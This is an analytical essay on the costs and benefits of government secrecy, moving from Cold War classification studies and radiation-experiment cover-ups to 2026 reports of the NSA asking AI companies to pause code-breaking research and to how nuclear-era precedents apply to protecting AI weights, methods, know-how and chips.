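The value of keeping a secret depends partly on how soon a rival would learn it anyway. In 1969 the Defense Science Board (1970), which advised the Pentagon, asked a task force led by the physicist Frederick Seitz to study this question. Its nine members included Edward Teller, a prominent advocate of nuclear weapons development.

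The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised the Pentagon not to count on keeping vital information secret for more than one year, because rivals might discover it themselves, steal it or learn it in some other way. The task force listed no sample of secrets and no dates, so these figures are expert judgements rather than measurements.

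The cases with known dates suggest that secrets last closer to five years than one year. Soviet physicists reached the principle of the two-stage hydrogen bomb about three years after the Americans, and academic cryptographers took about four to six years to match Britain's secret discoveries. The task force pointed out that Britain and China developed hydrogen bombs quickly. But France did not test one until 1968, 17 years after the American breakthrough, so some secrets can be kept from some countries for much longer.

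The task force thought the Pentagon would benefit from classifying perhaps 90 percent less technical information. Research and most early development would be open. Officials would focus on classifying detailed designs and manufacturing techniques, especially as a weapon neared deployment. They would set a release date for each document, usually within one to five years, and would still protect war plans, intelligence sources and the weaknesses of weapons in service. The members argued that officials could enforce the rules more strictly if there were fewer secrets. Some members would have preferred complete openness, even if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate, but the group decided this was impractical.

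The task force argued that secrecy had slowed American technology, citing the rapid progress in microwave electronics and computers after the government released wartime research in 1946, and in reactors after the declassifications of the mid-1950s. It also doubted that transistors would have developed so well in secret. None of these examples has a comparison group. Gross found that the fields with the most secrecy orders, including radar, were already growing before the war, which suggests that microwave electronics would have advanced quickly anyway.

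The members also reported that secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit the best scientists. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within ten years if this continued. Secrecy isolated the laboratories' scientists from their peers, but opposition to the Vietnam War may also have put off recruits.

The Defense Science Board had told the Pentagon that its classification system needed "major surgery". Little changed.

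### What the government spent, and how much it classified needlessly

A commission that Congress created in the 1990s, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, considered the financial costs of secrecy, which the Seitz task force had not. The commission's 1997 report put the cost of protecting classified information in 1995 at more than $5.6 billion, of which government agencies spent $2.7 billion and companies $2.9 billion. The total excluded the Central Intelligence Agency, whose figures were classified.

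The company figure, which came from a sample of 23 firms, is very uncertain. An industry survey in 1989 had extrapolated $13.8 billion from 14 firms. Government Executive's *Agencies criticized for overclassifying information* (2004) reports that companies spent about $1 billion a year from 1998 onwards. These differences probably reflect changes in method as well as in spending. The government's costs rose to about $5.6 billion in fiscal 2002, again excluding the CIA.

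These sums include spending on background checks, guards and secure computers, but not on experiments that scientists repeated because they could not read one another's reports. The commission thought such costs were "difficult, if not impossible, to quantify" precisely, but believed anyone seriously assessing secrecy had to consider them.

Nobody knew how much of the secrecy was unnecessary. According to the Moynihan Commission's *Rethinking Classification*, the office that oversaw the system estimated that between 1 and 10 percent of classified documents did not need to be secret. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees had proposed rules under which about 90 percent would no longer qualify. Rodney McDaniel, a former National Security Council official, also thought that only a tenth of classification protected legitimate secrets. The estimates differed partly because the House staff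 applied stricter rules for classification than those in force.

Even the amount of classified material was unclear. Agencies reported about 3.5 million decisions to classify in 1995, but they extrapolated from samples, and one decision could cover a single page or several hundred. Fewer than 5,400 officials could make the initial decision to classify information, but about three million other people could mark a document secret because it drew on classified material or seemed to fall under an official guide. Most of those three million had little or no training.

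The commission's examples illustrate the problem better than the totals do. One intelligence agency classified a memorandum inviting employees' families to visit because its signer worked under cover. Without the name, the whole document could have been released. Officials who gave the commission secret briefings sometimes could not explain why their slides were classified.

The Moynihan Commission acknowledged that agencies were improving and that the number of classification decisions was the lowest since records began in 1979, but it still wanted Congress to govern the system by law. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan Commission calls for overhaul of secrecy system*, the commission proposed that secrecy end after ten years unless an agency renewed it, and that information be released after 30 years unless an agency could show that disclosure would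 cause harm. In 2016 Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, told Congress that most of the recommendations had never been carried out (Blanton (2016), in *National Security Archive Director Tom Blanton Testifies Today on Arbitrary and Capricious*).

### Radiation experiments

Some unnecessary secrecy was deliberate. During the 1940s, doctors working for the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. In December 1946 a medical official recommended releasing a report on two of the patients, because it contained nothing that the declassification guide protected. The new Atomic Energy Commission refused. *The AEC's Reaction*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, recounts that a declassification officer warned that the report exposed the government to "a devastating lawsuit", because it did not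 mention the patients' consent.

The Commission reclassified the report in March 1947. That July an officer at the Argonne laboratory asked it to reconsider, reporting that the laboratory's biology and health directors thought release would not harm the national interest. The Commission refused again, because the injections had not been meant to treat the patients. A fuller report followed in 1950. Safety procedures for plutonium workers relied on that report's data, but the public could not see it until 1971.

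This was also general policy. *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) quotes a 1947 Commission memorandum that ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments if the documents might harm public opinion "or result in legal suits". The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that until 1994 the government did not disclose full details of 250 deliberate radiation releases near Pueblo Indian lands in New Mexico.

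The advisory committee, a presidential inquiry that reported in 1995, had access to many of the original documents, so the evidence of why the government kept secrets is unusually strong. The committee recommended compensation for people whose participation the government had hidden to avoid embarrassment or liability. But some of the harm could not be undone. Agencies had kept such poor records that people exposed to fallout could not find out what had happened to them, and many no longer believed official statements about radiation.

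In the *ACHRE Report*, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments accepted that some of the secrecy had been justified. It also found that since about 1950 the government had very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. The inquiry therefore shows how officials could misuse classification, but not how often they did so in other fields.

### What secrecy cost Soviet science

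The Soviet Union imposed much heavier secrecy than the United States. In *Soviet Science and Weapons Acquisition*, a RAND Corporation study for the Corson panel, Alexander (1982) examined how this secrecy affected Soviet military research. Scientists on secret projects could rarely travel abroad and had trouble publishing, which hurt their careers. At the Paris Air Show, a Soviet aircraft designer told Alexander that only people from the civilian side of his bureau were allowed to come.

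Some Soviet scientists said secrecy made it easier to hide poor work, because few outsiders could criticise it. Good scientists then avoided military projects, and weaker ones used them to advance their careers. Scientists on these projects might receive an abstract problem without learning its purpose, and send the answer to a numbered postbox. They envied Western researchers, who could telephone someone working on the same question.

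The costs had limits. Military contracts brought scarce equipment, so institutes competed for them. Nearly half of the Academy of Sciences' institutes seem to have done some military work. Alexander did not think scientists' reluctance was a major obstacle to government policy. His sources disagreed about whether military scientists were worse than civilian ones. Much of his evidence came from émigrés, who had seen only part of the system and may have been unusually critical of it.

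The effects of secrecy are also hard to separate from those of the rest of the Soviet system. Parrott (1981), in *Information Transfer in Soviet Science and Engineering*, found that Soviet researchers made poor use of foreign publications and struggled to obtain patents and engineering documents. He blamed suspicion of the outside world, but also bad coordination and organisations that tried to be self-sufficient. Central planning would have caused some of these problems even without secrecy. Still, secrecy had critics inside the Soviet Union as well as among émigrés and Americans. According to The Scientist's *Soviet Scientist Raps Secrecy*, Vitali Goldanski, a member of the Soviet academy, wrote in a popular Soviet magazine that secrecy and the exclusion of Western information were badly damaging Soviet science.

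### Why the benefits are harder to measure

Alexander proposed three conditions for restricting scientific information: the United States can control it, a rival could gain something militarily important from it, and controlling it would prevent more harm than it would do to American research. The third condition requires estimating harm that never happened.

Successful secrecy is harder to detect than failed secrecy because it leaves no visible event, whereas a failure may leave a confession or a copied microchip. A rival that does not build a weapon may lack the secret, but it may also lack the money, the materials or the wish to build one. Impurities in the graphite, for example, explain Germany's failure with it better than Fermi's silence does, though the failure long looked like a success for secrecy. Estimates of what espionage saved the Soviet bomb project have a similar weakness,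 because nobody can observe how the project would have gone without the spies.

The best evidence that secrecy works may itself be secret. The Moynihan Commission could cite the protection of Allied codebreaking in the Second World War and of Lockheed's spy-plane work in the 1950s, but it noted that most recent wartime successes were still classified. Admiral Inman had the same difficulty when he told Congress that publications had caused the country to lose intelligence. The public record therefore probably understates what secrecy achieves. But the hidden successes are not necessarily large, since officials choose which secrets to describe and outsiders cannot check the rest.

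Some costs are just as hard to see, such as an invention that nobody pursued. Gross could detect them because the government lifted thousands of secrecy orders on one day and left records of which inventions the orders had covered. A similar study of the benefits would need a rival's records of what it was looking for and when it found it. The Farewell papers contain some of this information for Soviet collectors in the late 1970s, but they show much more about what the Soviet Union obtained than about what secrecy kept from it.

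## Does the cryptography precedent fit AI code-breaking in 2026?

Late in 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked researchers at AI companies to stop some of their work on ciphers. The researchers' models had found weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

### What happened between July and December

In July Anthropic was still publishing its code-breaking results. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

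In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

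The government had confirmed part of this on 2 December, when the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited the companies' disclosures and warned of "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other federal offices said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Investors struggled to interpret the warnings. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than a fifth of its value.

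The reports that the NSA asked for a pause rest on unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* story of 3 December, which said the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the NSA. Three days later, Reuters cited two people who said Google had paused too, in a story that also ran in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. They said Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

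VandeHei (2026) reports in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer, but that it was unclear whether every company had complied. The three news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied that the NSA had asked them to pause.

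The scope of the pause is also unclear. On 30 November, well after the reported pause began, Anthropic published research on the mathematics behind some post-quantum ciphers. It may have finished that work before the pause, or the pause may have applied only to older ciphers.

Reuters' sources also described three rules that the NSA was considering and had shared with the companies:

- People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography research.
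- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in ciphers.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them. OpenAI and Anthropic had already started on the second of these, saying they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

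### How 2026 differs from 1981

The voluntary review system that academics and the NSA agreed in 1981 is the closest precedent, but it differed in several ways.

| | 1981 review system | 2026 requests and proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Mostly university academics | Employees of three AI companies |
| What the NSA wanted | To see papers and suggest changes | A pause in research, and possibly clearances and a first look at findings |
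| Legal force | Voluntary | Pauses reportedly by request; legal force of the proposals unknown |
| Main worry | New ciphers that would protect foreign messages | Weaknesses in ciphers already in use |
| Outside advice | A panel of cleared experts, whose advice the NSA could reject | None reported |
| Public knowledge | Published terms | Mostly press reports from unnamed sources |

In 1981 researchers could study whatever they liked, and the NSA commented only on the results. Of the 2026 proposals, only the first look resembles that system. A pause prevents researchers from producing results at all.

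Compliance may also be less voluntary for an AI company than it was for a professor, who could ignore the NSA with few consequences. VandeHei reports, again without naming sources, that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. If that is true, a company that wants to release its next model has a strong reason to agree to a request. But voluntary restraint is easier to organise among three companies than across a whole academic field. The 1981 system broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied, and a voluntary system for AI could break down too if more companies build models this capable.

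Security clearances would go much further than anything academics accepted in 1981. Reuters noted that the government has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. The companies employ researchers from many countries, and Wheatley reports that experts told Reuters foreign staff might have to stop working even on research they had written themselves. Cold War clearance boards also excluded many people who had never endangered a secret. *The NSA looks to tighten its grip on AI companies and research* (Oreskovic, 2026) asks whether the enforcer would be the NSA, which much of the industry distrusts, or a more conventional regulator.

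Suppressing public-key cryptography would have left American banks and companies less secure. AI code-breaking research instead finds weaknesses in ciphers, and knowledge of a weakness helps attackers until defenders replace the cipher. This is the most important difference between the two cases, and it makes the argument for temporary secrecy stronger in 2026 than it was in 1981.

The NSA's public position has changed too. In 1979 its director worried that academic codebreaking would lead foreign targets to improve their ciphers. In 2026 the agency publicly urged the operators of American systems to replace their ciphers, although foreign governments could follow the same advice. This suggests that the agency prioritised defence, at least once the companies had told it about the weaknesses.

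### A simple model of exposure

Whether secrecy helps depends on how long defenders take to replace the cipher and how long a rival takes to rediscover the weakness or steal the finding, both counted from the day someone first finds the weakness. The period of exposure is the first time minus the second, or zero if the defenders finish first.

The numbers below are invented to show how the model works. They are not estimates.

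| Policy | Defenders replace the cipher after | Rival has the weakness after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 24 months | 0 months | 24 months |
| Warn the public but hide the method | 30 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Hide everything, including the warning | 48 months | 20 months | 28 months |
| Warn, hide the method and pause research; the rival relies on theft | 32 months | 24 months | 8 months |
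| Warn, hide the method and pause research; the rival works alone | 32 months | 18 months | 14 months |

Publishing everything lets defenders move fastest, because engineers can test their own systems and managers can see that the danger is real, but it also reveals the weakness to the rival at once. Publishing a warning without the method slows the defenders by six months and the rival by 18, so exposure falls from 24 months to 12. Total secrecy is the worst policy here, because denying the rival the clue in the warning delays it by only two more months, while defenders keep to their ordinary timetable.

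In the last two rows, pausing research delays defenders by two months because they learn less about which systems are at risk. The pause helps if it delays a thief by six months, but it does harm if the rival was working independently. In general, a restriction helps if it delays the rival more than it delays the defenders.

The result depends heavily on how fast rivals can rediscover a weakness. If the rival in the second row needed three months instead of 18, exposure would be 27 months, which is worse than publishing everything.

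Nobody outside the companies and the government has good figures on how quickly others could rediscover a weakness found by AI. American academics took years to match Britain's secret work on public-key cryptography, but AI could make rediscovery much faster. Wheatley reports that some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones. That estimate is for general ability, and a Chinese laboratory would still have to look for the weakness and spend enough computing power on it. OpenAI and Anthropic both found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that rediscovery can be quick. However, they have not said whether they found the same ones, and without the dates outsiders cannot calculate the time between discoveries.

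More is known about how long defenders need to switch to new cryptography, which varies widely. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, instead of several years later. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports a 1 January deadline under the NSA's rules for national security systems. The first post-quantum standards appeared in 2024, and some governments' deadlines for switching run to 2035, according to *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026). The slowest cases may be devices with cryptography built into their hardware, which the NSA warned could be difficult or impossible to update. A code-breaking method could therefore stay secret long enough for a company to update its servers, but not long enough to protect older equipment.

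The model also understates the danger to messages that a rival has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted information now in order to read it later. Suppose defenders replace a cipher after 24 months and a rival breaks it after 30. Exposure in the model is zero, but if the rival recorded a diplomatic cable in month 10 that must stay secret for five years, it could read the cable in month 30, when the cable still needs 40 more months of secrecy. Early warning is valuable partly because each month of delay in replacing the cipher lets rivals record more messages that they can read later.

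If the companies knew enough in the summer to justify the December warning, months of secrecy may have added to that stock. But they may have found the important weaknesses only in the autumn.

### The case for restricting the research

The best argument for a pause is the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. He writes that the companies had not broken the encryption in question but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. A practical attack would be much more dangerous if stolen than a theoretical weakness. The companies are responsible for their own security, and by pausing they would avoid creating an attack that could be stolen.

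Further research on the old ciphers may also do little for defenders. Once they know they must switch, a second or third weakness in the same cipher rarely changes what they should do, although it might persuade some of them to hurry. A pause limited to those ciphers could give defenders more time to switch, with fairly little downside.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a 6 December podcast, and said the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when". He treated encryption as a special case, so his remarks do not support similar control over other AI research. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security, but his statement did not mention a pause.

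### The case against

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She also doubts that a few laboratories or one country can contain mathematical discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is common among cryptographers. OpenAI and Anthropic cited it in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused their own work.

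Her argument is most convincing for the replacement ciphers. If a pause stopped researchers from testing these, defenders might spend years installing a cipher with an undiscovered flaw and then have to replace it too. In July Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already choosing new ones, unless AI could solve all the hard mathematical problems on which ciphers depend. Green was writing before the companies announced weaknesses in cryptography already in use.

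The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes the proposed rules for similar reasons. Its response to the Reuters report, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (Castro, 2026), argues that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro notes that an outside computer scientist, Matt Blaze, found a serious flaw in the government's Clipper chip. A clearance rule might have kept someone like Blaze from looking for it.

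Castro also recalls that the NSA secretly influenced a federal standard for generating cryptographic keys to weaken it. The government withdrew the standard after leaks in 2013 exposed the agency's role. This history matters for the proposed first look because the NSA could use a newly reported weakness against foreign targets while American companies waited to hear about it. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that outsiders never know whether "the sword or the shield" is in charge at the agency. He also said there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

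Soghoian is right that the United States cannot keep a mathematical discovery to itself forever, but defenders need only enough time to switch to other cryptography. Giving the NSA a first look could help them if the agency had to warn them by a fixed date. Without a deadline, it could delay the warning for as long as it found the weakness useful, and none of the reports on the proposals mentions a deadline.

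## How far do the other precedents apply to AI?

Code-breaking is only a small part of AI research. A government that wanted to protect AI more broadly would have to decide which parts to protect, because they leak in different ways. A leading AI system depends on its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on algorithmic ideas, which are methods for training and running models more efficiently. Developers also need huge numbers of specialised chips and the know-how to apply those methods at a large scale.

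| Part of AI | Nearest precedent | Main similarity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Stolen bomb designs | A few files contain the results of costly work | A thief can run the model without rebuilding it |
| Algorithmic ideas | The principle of the hydrogen bomb | A short explanation can give the idea away | An idea can improve every later model |
| Know-how | Manufacturing "recipes" | People learn it by taking part | A rival can hire the people |
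| Chips | Plutonium and enriched uranium | They are physical, costly and made in few places | Better methods keep reducing the number needed |

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because it can show that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### Model weights

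The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but did not start the reactor that made plutonium for its own bomb until 1948. Someone who stole a model's weights could use the model immediately, given enough chips to run it. The Corson panel was somewhat reassured by the difficulty Soviet industry had in absorbing Western technology, but stolen weights would pose little such difficulty.

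In his 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, part of the series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compares stealing an AI model to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. The comparison exaggerates the danger for most models, because they soon become outdated. Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4, then a leading model, would not have helped China much. He worried about a future model that could do AI research, since a thief could use it to build better ones.

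In one respect weights are easier to protect than bomb secrets were, because a company can keep them on a small number of secure servers and off its employees' laptops. But it has to run copies of the model for its customers, often in many data centres, and Aschenbrenner argues that these data centres need as much protection as the ones used for training.

A rival can also learn from a model without stealing the file, by training its own model on the first one's answers. This technique is called distillation. The Navy's secret paint was hard to copy from a sample, but a company that sells access to a model gives its rivals useful training material with every answer.

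### Algorithmic ideas

The RAND Corporation, a think tank, has made the most detailed study of how AI methods could leak. For *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain such methods. The experts were most worried about people, including employees who give something away in conversation or at a conference. They said even an idea as important as attention, the central mechanism in modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

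The hydrogen bomb's principle was similarly compact, but it was useful for only one kind of weapon, and a country that knew it still had to make the materials. A better training method can improve every model a company builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore think some ideas are strategically more valuable than any single model, provided whoever steals them has the chips and engineers to use them.

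A successful product also shows competitors what is possible, much as Hiroshima did. RAND's example is the reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Outsiders could easily see that the approach worked and try to reproduce it. Other ideas, such as a subtle change in training, may not be visible in the product. The study also found little connection between how valuable an idea is and how easy it is to protect, so a company's most important secrets may not be the hardest to steal.

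### Know-how

The Corson panel worried most about the know-how that foreign visitors picked up during long stays. AI companies have a similar problem with staff, who can take what they know to a competitor. Aschenbrenner says he heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, emailed almost everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini model to offer them senior jobs. This is hearsay, but AI companies commonly recruit from competitors, whereas Soviet ministries could not openly hire engineers from IBM.

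The comparison also fails because much of what an AI engineer knows ends up in code and internal documents, which are easier to copy than a craftsman's skill. An internal AI assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may also reveal restricted work to an employee who should not see it.

### Chips

Chips are the closest thing AI has to a physical bottleneck. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes controlling advanced chips much as governments control uranium. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

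Hatz describes two limits to the comparison that supporters of chip controls acknowledge. Chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones would be harder for inspectors to detect. And once a company releases a model's weights, other people can run the model without the chips that trained it, while nothing similar happens with plutonium.

Chips also become more productive as methods improve. According to RAND, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's computing power but learns of new methods at the same time. Even if it never got more chips, it could match the leader's present model in about 27 months, because a tenfold saving takes a little over three halvings. If its computing power also grew fivefold a year, as RAND says it has for the leading models, it would take about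 ten months. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival, whereas a lack of plutonium stops a bomb maker however good its physicists are.

The United States does not fully control this bottleneck either. The Manhattan Project made bomb material in its own plants, but Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national AI project built from existing components could end up with Chinese sabotage devices in its data centres, and that replacing the suppliers would take years.

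### Companies, foreign staff and civilian customers

The federal government employed or paid most of the people who developed the atomic bomb. Private companies now build the leading AI models. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) calls this a departure from the history of nuclear weapons and space exploration. These companies pay for their own research and already keep their best methods secret from competitors, so the 1985 directive on fundamental research covers little of what they do.

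The Cold War argument about whether to publish has therefore partly become an argument about who decides what to keep secret. A company protects whatever gives it a commercial advantage, which may not be what would most help a hostile government. Commercial secrecy can also make safety work harder. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models but did not complete the deal.

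The government has few ways to take control. In October 2026 President Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). General Groves, by contrast, had the Army's money, laboratories and security officers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for letting agencies classify sensitive AI research, even at private companies. But Congress would have to define that research much more narrowly than "AI", or the law could make ordinary commercial software secret. The *Progressive* case also left the legal force of the born-secret doctrine unsettled.

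Clearances would be harder to introduce at AI companies than at Los Alamos, because so many of the companies' researchers are foreign. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss the Chinese nationals who work in American laboratories, and think it implausible that these laboratories could become secure against a superpower. Removing the Chinese nationals would close one route for leaks, but it could also send skilled people to Chinese companies, as the case of Qian Xuesen suggests.

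AI is also a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses, which makes it more like the computer chips that troubled the Corson panel than like a nuclear weapon. Work on a leading model would often meet the panel's first two criteria for restriction, because the field moves fast and the results have both civilian and military uses. But it would often fail the fourth, which requires that a rival cannot get the same thing elsewhere.

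Chinese companies are the main reason American restrictions on AI would have limited effect. Most of them release their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. By March 2026, other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An American restriction cannot withdraw a capability that anyone can already download from a Chinese laboratory, but it could still protect methods and models that are more advanced than anything Chinese companies have released.

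### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 several people proposed copying the wartime project more directly. Aschenbrenner argued that leading laboratories had the security of ordinary start-ups, with hardly any background checks and thousands of people able to learn the most important secrets. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months they would leak to the Chinese government the main breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks. He wanted staff to have security clearances and work in secure rooms, and data centres to have no outside connections and be physically protected like military bases. A security expert had told him that only something close to a government project could reduce China's chance of stealing AGI weights to below ten percent.

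In November 2024 the US–China commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. After the change of administration, Energy Secretary Chris Wright also made the comparison, calling the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project" in March 2025, according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

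Aschenbrenner cited Fermi's unpublished measurement of graphite to support his case for secrecy. He wrote that the Germans had made an error that doomed their bomb programme, and that they could not correct it without Fermi's result. But Park and colleagues found that the German graphite really was too impure, which undermines the example.

The wartime project is also a poor example of security, because concentrating the design work at Los Alamos helped the spies there. A central AI project could have the same weakness. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a project that isn't careful and secure enough might harm national security more than leaving development to companies would.

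Supporters and sceptics of secrecy disagree about how much time it could gain. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one or two years would give the United States room to make very powerful AI safe, but that a lead of one or two months would not. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2022 study Hatz discusses, argued from the history of Soviet spying that important ideas would leak even with security as good as at Los Alamos, so developers should not put off safety research in the hope of a long lead at the end.

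Hendrycks and colleagues object that a race for dominance assumes rivals will accept falling permanently behind. They expect other governments to threaten or sabotage any bid for dominance, and think that fear of sabotage could deter each side from trying. Hendrycks told Lawfare that neither country could count on a substantial lead. The nuclear precedent supports only part of this argument. Stalin refused to accept an American monopoly, but he responded with his own crash programme and did not attack American plants.

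*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that an American national project would alarm other countries and probably fail, though it notes that the government could more easily slow or stop AI development if fewer organisations were doing it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says a fully state-run project is very unlikely because of its cost, legal obstacles and the government's lack of capacity. It favours a partnership between companies and allied governments, and warns that excluded allies could pool their resources in a competing project. This concern is realistic, since Britain decided to build its own bomb after Congress cut off cooperation in 1946.

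### What strong security would cost

RAND divides security for algorithmic ideas into five levels. The first two are mostly good practice for any technology company, such as encrypting devices and sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it. The fourth is meant to stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. It includes reviews of publications, strict rules on foreign travel and a ban on wireless internet in secure areas. At the fifth, researchers would work only on isolated networks at approved sites, where they might also have to live, and nobody could work in more than one secret compartment.

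Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that this last rule would be especially hard to follow in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Compartmentalisation had already caused problems at Oak Ridge and in the Soviet hydrogen bomb project.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security would slow research but argues that keeping 90 percent of the pace is better than losing the whole advantage to theft. The 90 percent figure is illustrative. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* expects that security strong enough to stop a major state would greatly slow both safety research and other AI research. Nobody has measured the effect, though Gross's study of wartime patents suggests that it could hurt small companies most.

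### The case for open publication

Defenders of openness agree with the Corson panel that research advances faster when scientists can read each other's work. They also think secrecy damages decisions and relations between countries. Hatz's review includes a 2021 study of early nuclear diplomacy in which Zaidi and Dafoe concluded that secrecy can severely harm deliberation inside organisations and undermine the trust that cooperation requires.

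China's open models are the best current evidence for this view. Luong describes a loop in which cheap, downloadable models attract users, whose improvements and experience attract more users. She thinks this helps Chinese companies stay close to the leaders with fewer chips. But Chinese companies also benefit from American research, low prices and a large domestic industry, so openness may not explain most of their success.

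The main argument against releasing a model is that nobody can recall it. RAND points out that small teams can use fairly cheap techniques to make a public model more capable without training one from scratch. If a released model turned out to be a few such improvements away from helping with a biological weapon, its developer could do little about it. Published physics papers were rarely as directly dangerous, because their readers still had to build reactors or factories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether wide sharing is better overall, and think the answer could change as new capabilities appear.

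### What the known thefts show

The best-documented AI theft is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the indictment that Aschenbrenner quotes, he copied confidential material into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he took thousands of pages for the benefit of China. Telangana Today's *US jury convicts ex-Google employee of stealing AI secrets for China* reports that this was the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

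The punishment was light. In September 2026 the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

The case supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a large company's security could be easy to evade, but it does not show that his forecast came true. Ding took information about Google's AI supercomputers in 2022 and 2023, before his essay appeared, and the verdict does not establish that Chinese engineers used it to build a better model. But the number of convictions is a poor guide to the number of thefts. Historians were still identifying Los Alamos spies more than seventy years later.

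### How quickly rivals catch up

Better evidence is available on how long American companies keep their lead. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capability, found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. In a separate comparison, the group found that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

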